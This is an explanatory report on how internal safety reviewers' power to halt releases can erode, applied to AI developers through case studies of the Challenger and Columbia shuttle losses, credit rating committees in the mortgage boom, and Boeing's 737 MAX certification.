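# Early warning signs that internal stop authority at AI developers is eroding

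## What stop authority is and how it is lost

Stop authority is an internal reviewer's power to delay or refuse a release, a training run or an approval on safety grounds. A reviewer is a person or committee that judges whether a product may proceed but does not own it. Credit rating agencies, aircraft makers and drug regulators have relied on such reviewers, as do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

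An imagined frontier developer plans to release a model on a Thursday. On the Monday before, its safety committee reads test results showing that the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that the filter meant to block such requests lets too many through. The committee votes against release. The head of product wants to keep the date, and the chief executive may or may not have the right to overrule the vote. The board may hear of the disagreement that night, at its next quarterly meeting, or never.

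The effect of the committee's vote depends on the kind of review. Under advisory review, management may ignore the committee, so the chief executive can read its memo and still release on Thursday. Under suspensive review, a "no" halts the release until a higher body, in this case the board, decides. Under binding review, management cannot reverse the committee, and the product team has to repair the filter and come back. An override is a decision by management to proceed against a reviewer's recorded objection. The committee might also settle for conditional approval, which is permission to proceed while listed safety conditions are still unmet. For example, it could allow the release on Thursday on the condition that the filter is repaired within a month. The safety benefit then depends on whether anyone checks the repair when the month is up.

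The committee takes its standard from a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards before work may continue. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger the safeguards. One threshold that Anthropic used in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published such policies by December 2025. Nine of them stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions take effect only when a person judges that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards fall short, and stop authority protects that judgement. At release, the developer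 usually also publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. A developer can report every test in the system card without disclosing that a reviewer objected.

### Formal and real authority

A committee can hold a binding veto and still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects to propose. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. A superior who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite. A superior who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because on average that beats doing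 nothing. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project, $\alpha$ (at most 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is her cost of finding out. The first term covers the decisions she really makes. The second covers those she only signs, and there the subordinate has real authority without any formal right.

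In an AI developer, the safety committee corresponds to the model's superior and the product team to its subordinate. In the simplest version of the model, $\alpha$ is the chance that both sides prefer the same project. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a fully informed committee would reject one proposal in ten. If the committee fully investigates 60 per cent of its cases, 4 proposals in every 100 go through that it would have stopped if fully informed. If it fully investigates only 20 per cent, the figure rises to 8, even though its veto is unchanged.

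Overload and hurry both lower $E$. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with more subordinates learns less about each, and that she spends less time investigating products that will become obsolete sooner. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. A commercial boom tends to bring both more products per reviewer and shorter product lives, so on this account reviewers should lose real authority in the years when they look busiest.

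In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect interference put less work into finding good projects. That conclusion suits a firm whose plausible projects are all at least somewhat profitable. It suits safety review less well, because some releases may do serious harm. A footnote in the paper covers a similar case, in which an uninformed superior can still use her right to refuse by approving nothing until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. An overworked reviewer therefore keeps some power as long as the people who want the release must prove it safe. If the reviewer must instead prove it dangerous, she can block it only with evidence she has found herself.

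Real authority can also exceed formal authority. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had never flown colder than 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The launch decision was NASA's, but George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at its Marshall Space Flight Center, told the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that although he had been "somewhat appalled" by Thiokol's reading of the data, he would not have recommended a launch over its objection. Thiokol's advice worked as a veto for about half an hour, until its managers withdrew it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

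### Four ways to lose it

Reviewers can lose the power to stop work even if the organisation chart stays the same. This can happen in four ways, all of which occurred in the shuttle programme: management can overrule reviewers, work around them or change the rule they apply, or reviewers can stop objecting of their own accord.

Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers during a half-hour break from the teleconference with NASA. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, the senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then said that the company had to make a management decision, and asked the vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Boisjoly never disputed their right to do so. The group had reversed the burden of proof.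 Lund later testified that they had drifted into looking for proof that the motor would fail, and could not find any.

Senior officials may not learn that an objection was overridden unless somebody reports it to them. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Presidential Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that NASA would not have launched if it had known, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

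It is harder to tell whether Thiokol's managers gave way to undue pressure, meaning an attempt by people with a commercial interest to change a reviewer's finding by means other than evidence. The Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". But Mason testified that the NASA managers' remarks had not made much difference to his thinking, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, had made technical counter-arguments as well as complaining about the schedule. A reviewer who changes position because of a better argument has lost no authority, but from the outside this can look the same as giving way to pressure.

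Other reviewers kept their role but were not consulted. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team that took the key decisions during the countdown. NASA had few safety staff to invite. Its Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another a tenth. Reporting lines, the chains of managers who set a reviewer's pay, tasks and promotion, made matters worse. At Marshall, the head of reliability answered to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The same difficulty arises in delegated certification, where a manufacturer's own employees certify compliance on the regulator's behalf while drawing a salary from the company under review.

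Stop authority can also be weakened by changing the rule, which is less noticeable than either of the other two ways. Until 1983 the shuttle's project offices had to report problems with flight-critical hardware to the programme office above them. A revision that year limited this requirement to problems with shared hardware and the interfaces between elements. The Presidential Commission was somewhat puzzled to find that the request came from the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center, who wanted to streamline the system. Rules can therefore be loosened without pressure from the commercial side.

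A second rule stayed in place but lost its force. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged both O-rings in a nozzle joint, the booster project placed a "launch constraint" on the flights that followed, a formal finding serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row. The copy that reached the Presidential Commission had a handwritten note that the project manager could lift it. An AI developer could similarly keep a rule but weaken it by raising a capability threshold or placing a model in a lower risk class.

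### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years studying why people who knew about the O-ring problem had let the shuttle keep flying. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that she began by assuming managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Partway through the hearing transcripts, she decided that she had misread them and that the apparent violations were consistent with NASA's own rules. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation come to treat as normal and acceptable what an outsider would see as deviant.

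The shuttle's designers had not expected the joints to seal badly. When the first eroded O-ring came back, engineers analysed it, judged that the joint could tolerate the damage, and let the shuttle fly. That decision set a precedent. The next eroded ring counted as the joint behaving as predicted, and each worse one widened the range of damage that engineers regarded as within their experience. Some flights in between had little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Vaughan explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers could not observe the rings in flight. They had to rely on what came back, and the shuttle kept returning. In the first nine flights, they found one damaged O-ring in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such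 damage, but nobody plotted the trend.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes two further conditions that kept the process going. One was a "culture of production", in which schedule and cost mattered as much as engineering, so an ambiguous problem could not delay a flight while someone studied it properly. She calls the other structural secrecy. NASA's pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open to all, but it passed the O-rings every time because the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers had the right to decide but an $E$ close to zero.

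At the imagined AI developer, the process might start with a filter that lets through 2 per cent of dangerous requests. The committee accepts this once, under time pressure, and nothing bad happens. At the next release, the filter lets through 3 per cent. The committee should compare this with the standard in the framework, but instead compares it with the 2 per cent it has already accepted.

Vaughan's reading, that managers followed the rules, conflicts with that of the Presidential Commission. The difference matters for warning signs because a compliance audit would catch the next case only if managers were breaking rules. Some evidence counts against Vaughan. NASA's procedures required project offices to tell the programme office about launch constraints, and the Commission found that the booster project had not done so. Boisjoly and Thompson also kept objecting to the end. In the Challenger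 case, managers seem to have normalized the risk over years and then overridden objections to it on one night.

Columbia fits the theory better. During the shuttle's launch in 2003, insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes the same sequence with foam as with O-rings, including the lowering of official risk categories. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers logged it as an "action" item, although they had classed every earlier loss from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly. The Board found no written record of growing concern like the one the booster engineers had left before Challenger. (Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its agreement with her is not an independent test.) An auditor may find no objections on file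 where reviewers have stopped objecting.

### The veto that nobody uses

The number of models a safety committee refuses does not by itself show whether it can stop one. Suppose two developers each submit 20 models to their safety committees over three years, and neither committee refuses any. At the first developer, product teams know that the committee will reject a weak case, so they repair or withdraw risky models before the meeting. At the second, the committee has a day to read 300 pages and always says yes.

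The expected number of refusals is the number of proposals multiplied by the share that are unsafe when they arrive, the chance that reviewers notice, and the chance that they act on what they notice. Zero refusals can therefore mean that the veto is deterring unsafe proposals, or that it has stopped working because reviewers don't notice them or don't act. Aghion and Tirole met the same problem in measuring real authority. Anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose. They also suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions benefit, and finding out who gets courted in the organisation. For example, product managers who seek out the safety committee weeks before a release presumably think that its answer could go against them. A leading indicator, a measurable sign that changes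 before the harm occurs, is more likely to turn up at that early stage than in the final votes.

Regular use of a veto may show only that reviewers can act when nobody disagrees about the danger. NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults that plainly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Vaughan points out that it would not do the same for ambiguous problems the shuttle seemed to tolerate. On 27 January 1986, the Mission Management Team called off Challenger's launch because of high crosswinds. The shuttle lifted off 23 hours later, and the two most senior officials in the programme did not know that anyone had objected to launching in the cold.

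## Credit rating committees in the mortgage boom

A credit rating committee can block a sale without voting no, by demanding more protection against loss before it grants the top grade, AAA. The bank behind the deal then earns less and may abandon it. The committees at Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest rating agencies, had this power throughout the American mortgage boom of the early 2000s. Yet Moody's alone gave AAA to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. In 2006 Moody's gave AAA to about 30 of these securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's AAA mortgage securities.

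### How a rating committee decides

To sell mortgage bonds, a bank pooled several thousand home loans and divided the borrowers' payments into tranches that took losses in a fixed order, starting with the lowest. Suppose the pool is worth $1 billion and the tranches beneath the top one add up to $200 million. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing until losses on the loans pass $200 million. If the rating committee requires $250 million of protection before it grants AAA, the bank has $50 million less to sell in AAA bonds, its most valuable product. Banks also bought the lower tranches of many such deals, pooled them and divided the pool again to create a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), most of which could also be rated AAA.

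An analyst at the agency took the bank's data on the loans, ran a model to estimate losses, read the legal documents and negotiated with the bankers over the structure. The analyst then recommended a rating to a committee of fellow analysts and managers, who decided by majority vote. After the sale, a surveillance team monitored the loans and could bring the rating back to a committee.

The committee's vote decided the rating, so its review was binding within the agency. But the bank paid for the rating and chose which agency gave it. Moody's, S&P and the smaller Fitch issued about 98 per cent of all ratings and collected 90 per cent of rating revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). S&P charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage deal and up to $750,000 for a CDO. An agency usually collected its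 full fee only if the bank used its rating. A bank that disliked one agency's demands could go to the other two, so a committee could not stop a sale by withholding its AAA.

In September 2007 the chief executive of Moody's, Raymond McDaniel, told his managing directors that the company had declined to rate some lower mortgage tranches in 2004 and 2005 because it did not think they were investment grade. Its competitors rated them, and McDaniel said that "no one cared because the machine just kept going."

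### More deals than reviewers

Moody's earned $199 million from rating structured products in 2000, a third of its revenue. In 2006 it earned $887 million from them, or 44 per cent. S&P's revenue from mortgage securities and CDOs rose from about $64 million in 2002 to about $265 million in 2006.

Moody's rated 220 CDOs in 2004, 363 in 2005 and 749 in 2006. Even if the CDO group had doubled its staff over those two years, each analyst would have handled 70 per cent more deals, and the group seems to have grown much less than that. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a team there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that staff numbers had not kept up and that by 2006 "each deal was a crisis". His colleague Gary Witt said that analysts had to develop new methods in their spare time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committees still had the right to decide, but $E$, their chance of finding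 out what a deal was worth, kept falling.

Moody's had record profits and could have afforded more people. Better models would also have helped, but Moody's did not introduce one built for the combined risks of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, gave his account to the House of Representatives in 2008 and to the Senate in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). His analysts had built a version of S&P's mortgage model on about 2.5 million loans by early 2003, and had analysed some 9.5 million by early 2004, including many of the newer and riskier types. S&P did not use this work while he was there. Raiter said managers saw no revenue in a better model because S&P already rated more than 90 per cent of mortgage deals.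 His account suggests that competition was not the only cause of such neglect, since S&P had little market share left to win.

### What people inside could see

Some of the pressure fell on individual reviewers. Richard Michalek joined Moody's in 1999 to analyse the legal documents behind complex deals. In *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010), he recalled that bankers had asked Moody's to keep him off their future deals, and that Brian Clarkson, a senior manager, had called him in to discuss their complaints. Michalek understood that further complaints would probably end his career there. He stayed until Moody's eliminated his position in December 2007. One request for a different analyst proves little, since the issuer might have found the first one slow or rude. But a manager who passes on a client's complaint with a threat to the reviewer's job is applying undue pressure, whatever the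 client's reasons.

Raiter had a similar experience at S&P in 2001, when he asked for data on the individual loans behind a CDO. A manager in the CDO group replied that any such request was "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE" and that Raiter had to produce an estimate anyway. The manager expected a judgement from a reviewer who lacked the evidence for it, although nobody overrode a vote.

Managers and analysts also discussed market share when they set the rules. In 2003, Clarkson suggested in an email that Moody's "refine our approach" because competitors were easing their standards to win business, according to Truthout. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported losing a large Japanese deal because S&P had asked for at least 10 per cent more protection than Moody's, and proposed a "paradigm shift" in S&P's thinking. That August, another S&P email announced a meeting to adjust the criteria for certain CDOs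 "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". A company may reasonably ask why it lost a contract, and sometimes its standard will have been needlessly strict. The August email is harder to defend because it gives the threat of losing deals as the reason for changing the criteria.

Once the criteria had changed, a committee could follow them faithfully and still approve a weak deal. Agencies also generally applied stricter versions of their models only to new deals, without reassessing existing ratings. Former employees told senators that managers had refused to reappraise old deals for fear of losing market share, as Risk.net reported in *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*. S&P emails from 2005 also mention a staff shortage and a lack of suitable models for the surveillance team.

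In August 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, began examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations of Select Credit Rating Agencies* (2008) describes committees that departed from the model without recording why. One agency regularly reduced the losses its model predicted on subprime second mortgages and had not published the practice. The examiners also found a message in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that the firm would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows". At some agencies, key participants in the rating process could still join discussions of fees.

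Rating committees exist partly to exercise judgement beyond the model, since no model covers everything. But if a committee gives a more favourable rating than the model did and doesn't write down why, an auditor cannot tell whether it used good judgement or did a client a favour.

McDaniel told Moody's board much of this in October 2007, three months after the mass downgrades had begun. His presentation is among the papers in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Committee Holds Hearing on the Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*. He wrote that some markets penalised quality, because issuers gave their business to the agency that asked for the least protection. He also listed the company's safeguards and explained how each could fail. For example, committees rather than individuals assigned ratings, but "entire committees, entire departments, are susceptible to market share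 objectives". Published methods limited a committee's discretion but still left it plenty of latitude.

S&P and Moody's also made admissions under legal pressure, in settlements with the Justice Department. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 without admitting that it had broken the law. In the agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that its business relations with issuers had influenced, at least in part, its decisions on testing and releasing updates to its CDO model. Staff had also reported in 2007 that many loans in the deals S&P was rating were delinquent, but S&P kept issuing and confirming favourable ratings. Moody's paid nearly $864 million in 2017 and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one without telling the general public.

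Reviewers sometimes refused to relax their standards. S&P kept its stricter requirement on a Japanese deal and lost the business. McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010) said in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that analysts' pay did not depend on fees from the companies they rated, and that Moody's had raised the protection it required on subprime deals by about 30 per cent between 2003 and 2006. That increase was far too small for the loans lenders were making by then.

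In September 2007, Kolchinsky learned that Moody's was about to downgrade many mortgage securities severely, while his own group was still rating new CDOs on the old assumptions. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his manager declined to act, so he went to the chief credit officer, and Moody's quickly changed the method. Some weeks later he had to leave the group. The escalation route worked, but colleagues who saw this may have been less willing to use it.

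### Adjustments and competition in the data

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined whether committees were generous as a rule. It compared the AAA tranches that one leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with the largest that the agency's own model would allow. The approved tranche was larger by about 12 percentage points of the deal on average, or some $60 million of extra AAA securities in a $500 million CDO.

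Griffin and Tang tested whether the extra reflected strengths that the model left out, such as a skilled manager or a better structure, and found that the likely factors explained little of it. Deals that did worse in the model received larger adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the committees had spotted hidden strengths, one would expect the downgrades to be milder. The agency had also loosened its default standard, and before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the standard for AA, the grade below. Taking both departures together, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB, near the bottom of investment grade.

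The evidence on competition is less settled. Fitch expanded through mergers in 1997 and 2000, and gained more market share in some industries than in others. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to study how competition affected corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose by a fraction of one step on the scale, became less closely related to bond yields, and got worse at predicting default.

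Fitch may have grown faster in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Both papers study corporate bonds, which thousands of companies each issue occasionally. Most mortgage deals came from a few banks, so an agency that lost one of those banks lost a stream of fees. Competition could well have had a stronger effect on mortgage ratings, though neither paper tests this.

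### Fee income against reputation

Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had "traded the firm's reputation for short-term profits". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models when such a trade would be profitable. In the model, an agency privately examines a product and receives a favourable or unfavourable signal. It can report the signal honestly or issue a good rating regardless. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants to publish it. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

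In simplified form, an agency with an unfavourable signal gains by inflating the rating when

$$\phi > e\,p\,\rho$$

Here $\phi$ is the fee, $e$ is the chance that the unfavourable signal is right, $p$ is the chance that a bad product visibly fails, and $\rho$ is the future profit that the agency loses if that happens. The left side is certain and immediate, while the right side is an expected loss, much of which falls later.

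Some invented numbers show how the balance can tip without any change in the agency's honesty or skill.

| Market | Fee $\phi$ | $e$ | $p$ | $\rho$ | Expected loss $e\,p\,\rho$ | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $0.5m | 0.8 | 0.25 | $4m | $0.80m | Honest rating |
| Boom | $0.7m | 0.8 | 0.15 | $4m | $0.48m | Inflated rating |
| Quiet, strong rival | $0.5m | 0.8 | 0.25 | $2m | $0.40m | Inflated rating |

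In the boom row, more investors trust ratings, so the agency can charge issuers more for a good one. Bad products also fail less often, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house at a profit or refinance. In the last row, a rival has taken half of the agency's future business, so the agency has less to protect. Competition in the model also lets an issuer collect proposed ratings from several agencies and publish only the best.

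In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (2013), Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found that ratings become less accurate in booms, when fees are high, defaults are rare and good analysts are expensive to keep. They let the value of reputation vary with the economy, which addresses the objection that a boom should make reputation more valuable because there are more future fees to lose. The result is weaker if good times tend to last, since the agency then expects many more profitable years, and stronger if everyone expects the boom to end.

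The value of $\rho$ seems to have been small, even though an agency had far more revenue to protect than a single fee. Moody's earned about $2 billion in 2006, compared with a fee of $750,000. But investors had limited freedom to punish an agency, because rules required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted these rules among the pressures for inflated ratings. The agencies' later market share also suggests that $\rho$ was small. The three largest had 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and still had 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023 (SEC 2025). If an agency's reputation can survive the collapse of the mortgage market, its managers have little commercial reason to protect a reviewer.

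### The case for honest error

After the September 2007 meeting, one Moody's managing director wrote that the errors made the company look "incompetent at credit analysis", or as if it had sold its soul for revenue, "or a little bit of both". The agencies' own defence has been closer to the first explanation. House prices had not fallen nationally in the decades their data covered, so their models gave a national fall very little weight. Many well-paid people outside the agencies made the same mistake. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost billions of dollars on large holdings of highly rated CDO tranches, which they would hardly have kept if they had known the ratings were wrong.

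CDOs also turned moderate errors into enormous ones, as Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009). Suppose a tranche absorbs a mortgage pool's losses between 4 and 8 per cent. It pays in full if losses are 4 per cent, as the analyst forecast, and nothing if they reach 8 per cent. Now suppose a CDO holds 100 such tranches from different pools, and its safest security, rated AAA, is protected against the failure of any 25. That protection looks generous as long as the pools fail independently. But if falling house prices push losses in every pool to 8 per cent, all 100 tranches fail and the AAA investors lose everything, even though the original forecast was wrong by only four percentage points.

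Honest error therefore explains much of the size of the collapse, but it explains the direction and timing of the errors less well. Analysts who were merely mistaken probably would not have given the most help to the deals that scored worst in their own model. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, tested the ratings against a simple model that used only information available when each deal was issued. They found that standards slipped between early 2005 and mid-2007, and that deals with visibly riskier loans performed worse than others with the same rating. So at least some of the missed risk was in data the agencies already had.

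A second paper by Griffin and Tang, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), comes closer to isolating the incentive. It compares the assumptions of two departments at the same agency. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which did not have to win business, and the gap helped to predict later downgrades. Both departments faced the same housing market, so a shared failure of foresight cannot explain the difference.

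The two explanations can also both apply to a single case. In early 2007 Moody's discovered that a coding error had inflated its model results for a group of complex European debt products by one and a half to three and a half steps. The error was innocent, but according to a 2010 SEC report of investigation, the rating committee then voted against correcting the ratings, in part because it feared for Moody's reputation. In the economic models, concern for reputation is what keeps an agency honest, but here it gave the committee a reason to hide a mistake.

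Many of the AAA CDOs would probably have failed even if every committee had followed its model exactly, because the mortgage ratings that went into the model were wrong. Commercial pressure made the outcome worse and helps explain why the agencies were slow to fix models that their own analysts had criticised.

### Separating sales from ratings

In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency for each new structured product, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only required the SEC to study the idea. Issuers still choose and pay their raters. The Act did require agencies to separate the people who sell ratings from those who decide them.

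Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners had found four smaller rating agencies that failed to keep their analytical and business divisions apart. An SEC rule that took effect in June 2015 bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations. Examiners can check fairly easily whether an analyst has sales duties, but they have to infer the analyst's motives from messages, meetings and pay. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2020, against Morningstar Credit Ratings, whose analysts had made marketing calls to prospective clients.

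SEC staff still found lapses in their 2024 examinations, which mainly covered ratings activity in 2023. At one small agency, a senior employee with a sales role told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency promptly called an unscheduled committee meeting. The agency denied that the employee was trying to influence ratings but accepted that it could look that way, and sent the employee a warning letter. SEC staff thought another small agency's system for measuring analysts' performance rewarded speed regardless of quality. The agency dropped the system after the staff objected, but they still saw weaknesses in its controls.

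Some agencies also still depart from their models without recording why. SEC staff reported that one large and one medium-sized agency had each failed to record why a rating differed materially from the result its model implied. The medium-sized agency had also adjusted a factor beyond the range in its published method without recording a reason. A second medium-sized agency overlooked a required method for about five years, although several committees reviewed the same company during that time. These failings are far smaller than those of 2006, and the staff had no findings for two of the ten agencies. The controls worked in at least one case, when a large agency discovered that an analyst had voted on a company whose securities the analyst owned, reported itself, convened a new committee and dismissed the analyst.

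The examiners can check whether an agency followed its method and kept its records. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or methods, so an agency can keep complete records and still issue inaccurate ratings.

Another rule bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones, a small agency, asked for an exemption in December 2025, after an insurance company requested many additional ratings by the end of the year. The SEC (2026) refused in March, reasoning that an agency would struggle to stay impartial towards a client whose departure would cost it so much.

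The refusal was also based on the kind of rating Egan-Jones sells. Much of its business is private ratings, which usually go only to the client who ordered them, so other investors cannot compare or question them. Insurers use private ratings to work out how much capital they must hold, and small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) describes research that found that ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understated risk. Either commercial pressure or poor models could explain this finding, and outsiders have much less information for determining which when the ratings are private.

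Egan-Jones had also applied to rate asset-backed securities again, thirteen years after the SEC revoked its registration for them. In the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the commissioners asked whether the company had the money and management to consistently produce ratings with integrity. They gave themselves until 12 August 2026 to decide. The SEC did not grant the registration, and Egan-Jones responded by explaining how it still hoped to get it.

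## Aircraft certification at Boeing

Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an airliner in the United States, so Boeing cannot choose a lenient reviewer as the mortgage banks did. But the FAA lets Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. In 2015 and 2016, at least one of these employees questioned a flight control system on the 737 MAX. Nobody passed the questions on to the FAA, and the aircraft entered service with the system's main weakness uncorrected. The system played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

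### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA has relied on delegated certification for more than 50 years. Its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005 and took full effect in 2009. Under this programme, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees who act for the agency.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA should handle anything new or safety-critical itself and delegate only well-understood, low-risk designs. Boeing's engineers run the tests and analyses meant to show that a design complies with the safety rules. On a delegated task, a unit member examines their work and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The FAA then reviews the unit's findings, concentrating on the riskiest, before issuing the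 type certificate that approves the design. Unit members can also inspect finished aircraft and issue each one's airworthiness certificate.

A unit member who finds that a design does not comply can therefore delay it until Boeing changes it or produces better evidence. But Boeing pays that member and supplies the supervisor.

Under the previous system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom also worked for manufacturers, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The threat may have been weaker than this suggests, since the FAA seldom removed anyone and once took more than three years to do it. After the change, Boeing itself appointed the members, who numbered about 1,500, and they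 dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA received fewer enquiries from individual engineers, as it had wanted, but it also heard less about their concerns.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites the report's staffing figures for the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. The office had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Each engineer oversaw about 60 unit members.

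People had warned about this before the MAX entered service. In 2015, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegation. The FAA's findings against companies often concerned paperwork. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They argued that auditors who arrived months or years later were unlikely to find an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in their members' jobs, but most of the FAA did learn about the MAX's unsafe feature only after a crash.

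### From the launch to the crashes

Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Keeping the old design meant pilots who already flew the 737 would need little new training, which made the aircraft more attractive to airlines. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to schedule.

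The MAX's larger engines sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when the angle was normal.

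The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected documents showing that people at Boeing knew a lot about this risk and that little of what they knew reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Several unit members later learn of the test but do not tell the FAA |
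| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and training. A unit member agrees | The committee has no evidence that the unit member told the FAA about the reasoning |
| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | The question stays inside Boeing |
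| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed | FAA test pilots know, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training do not |
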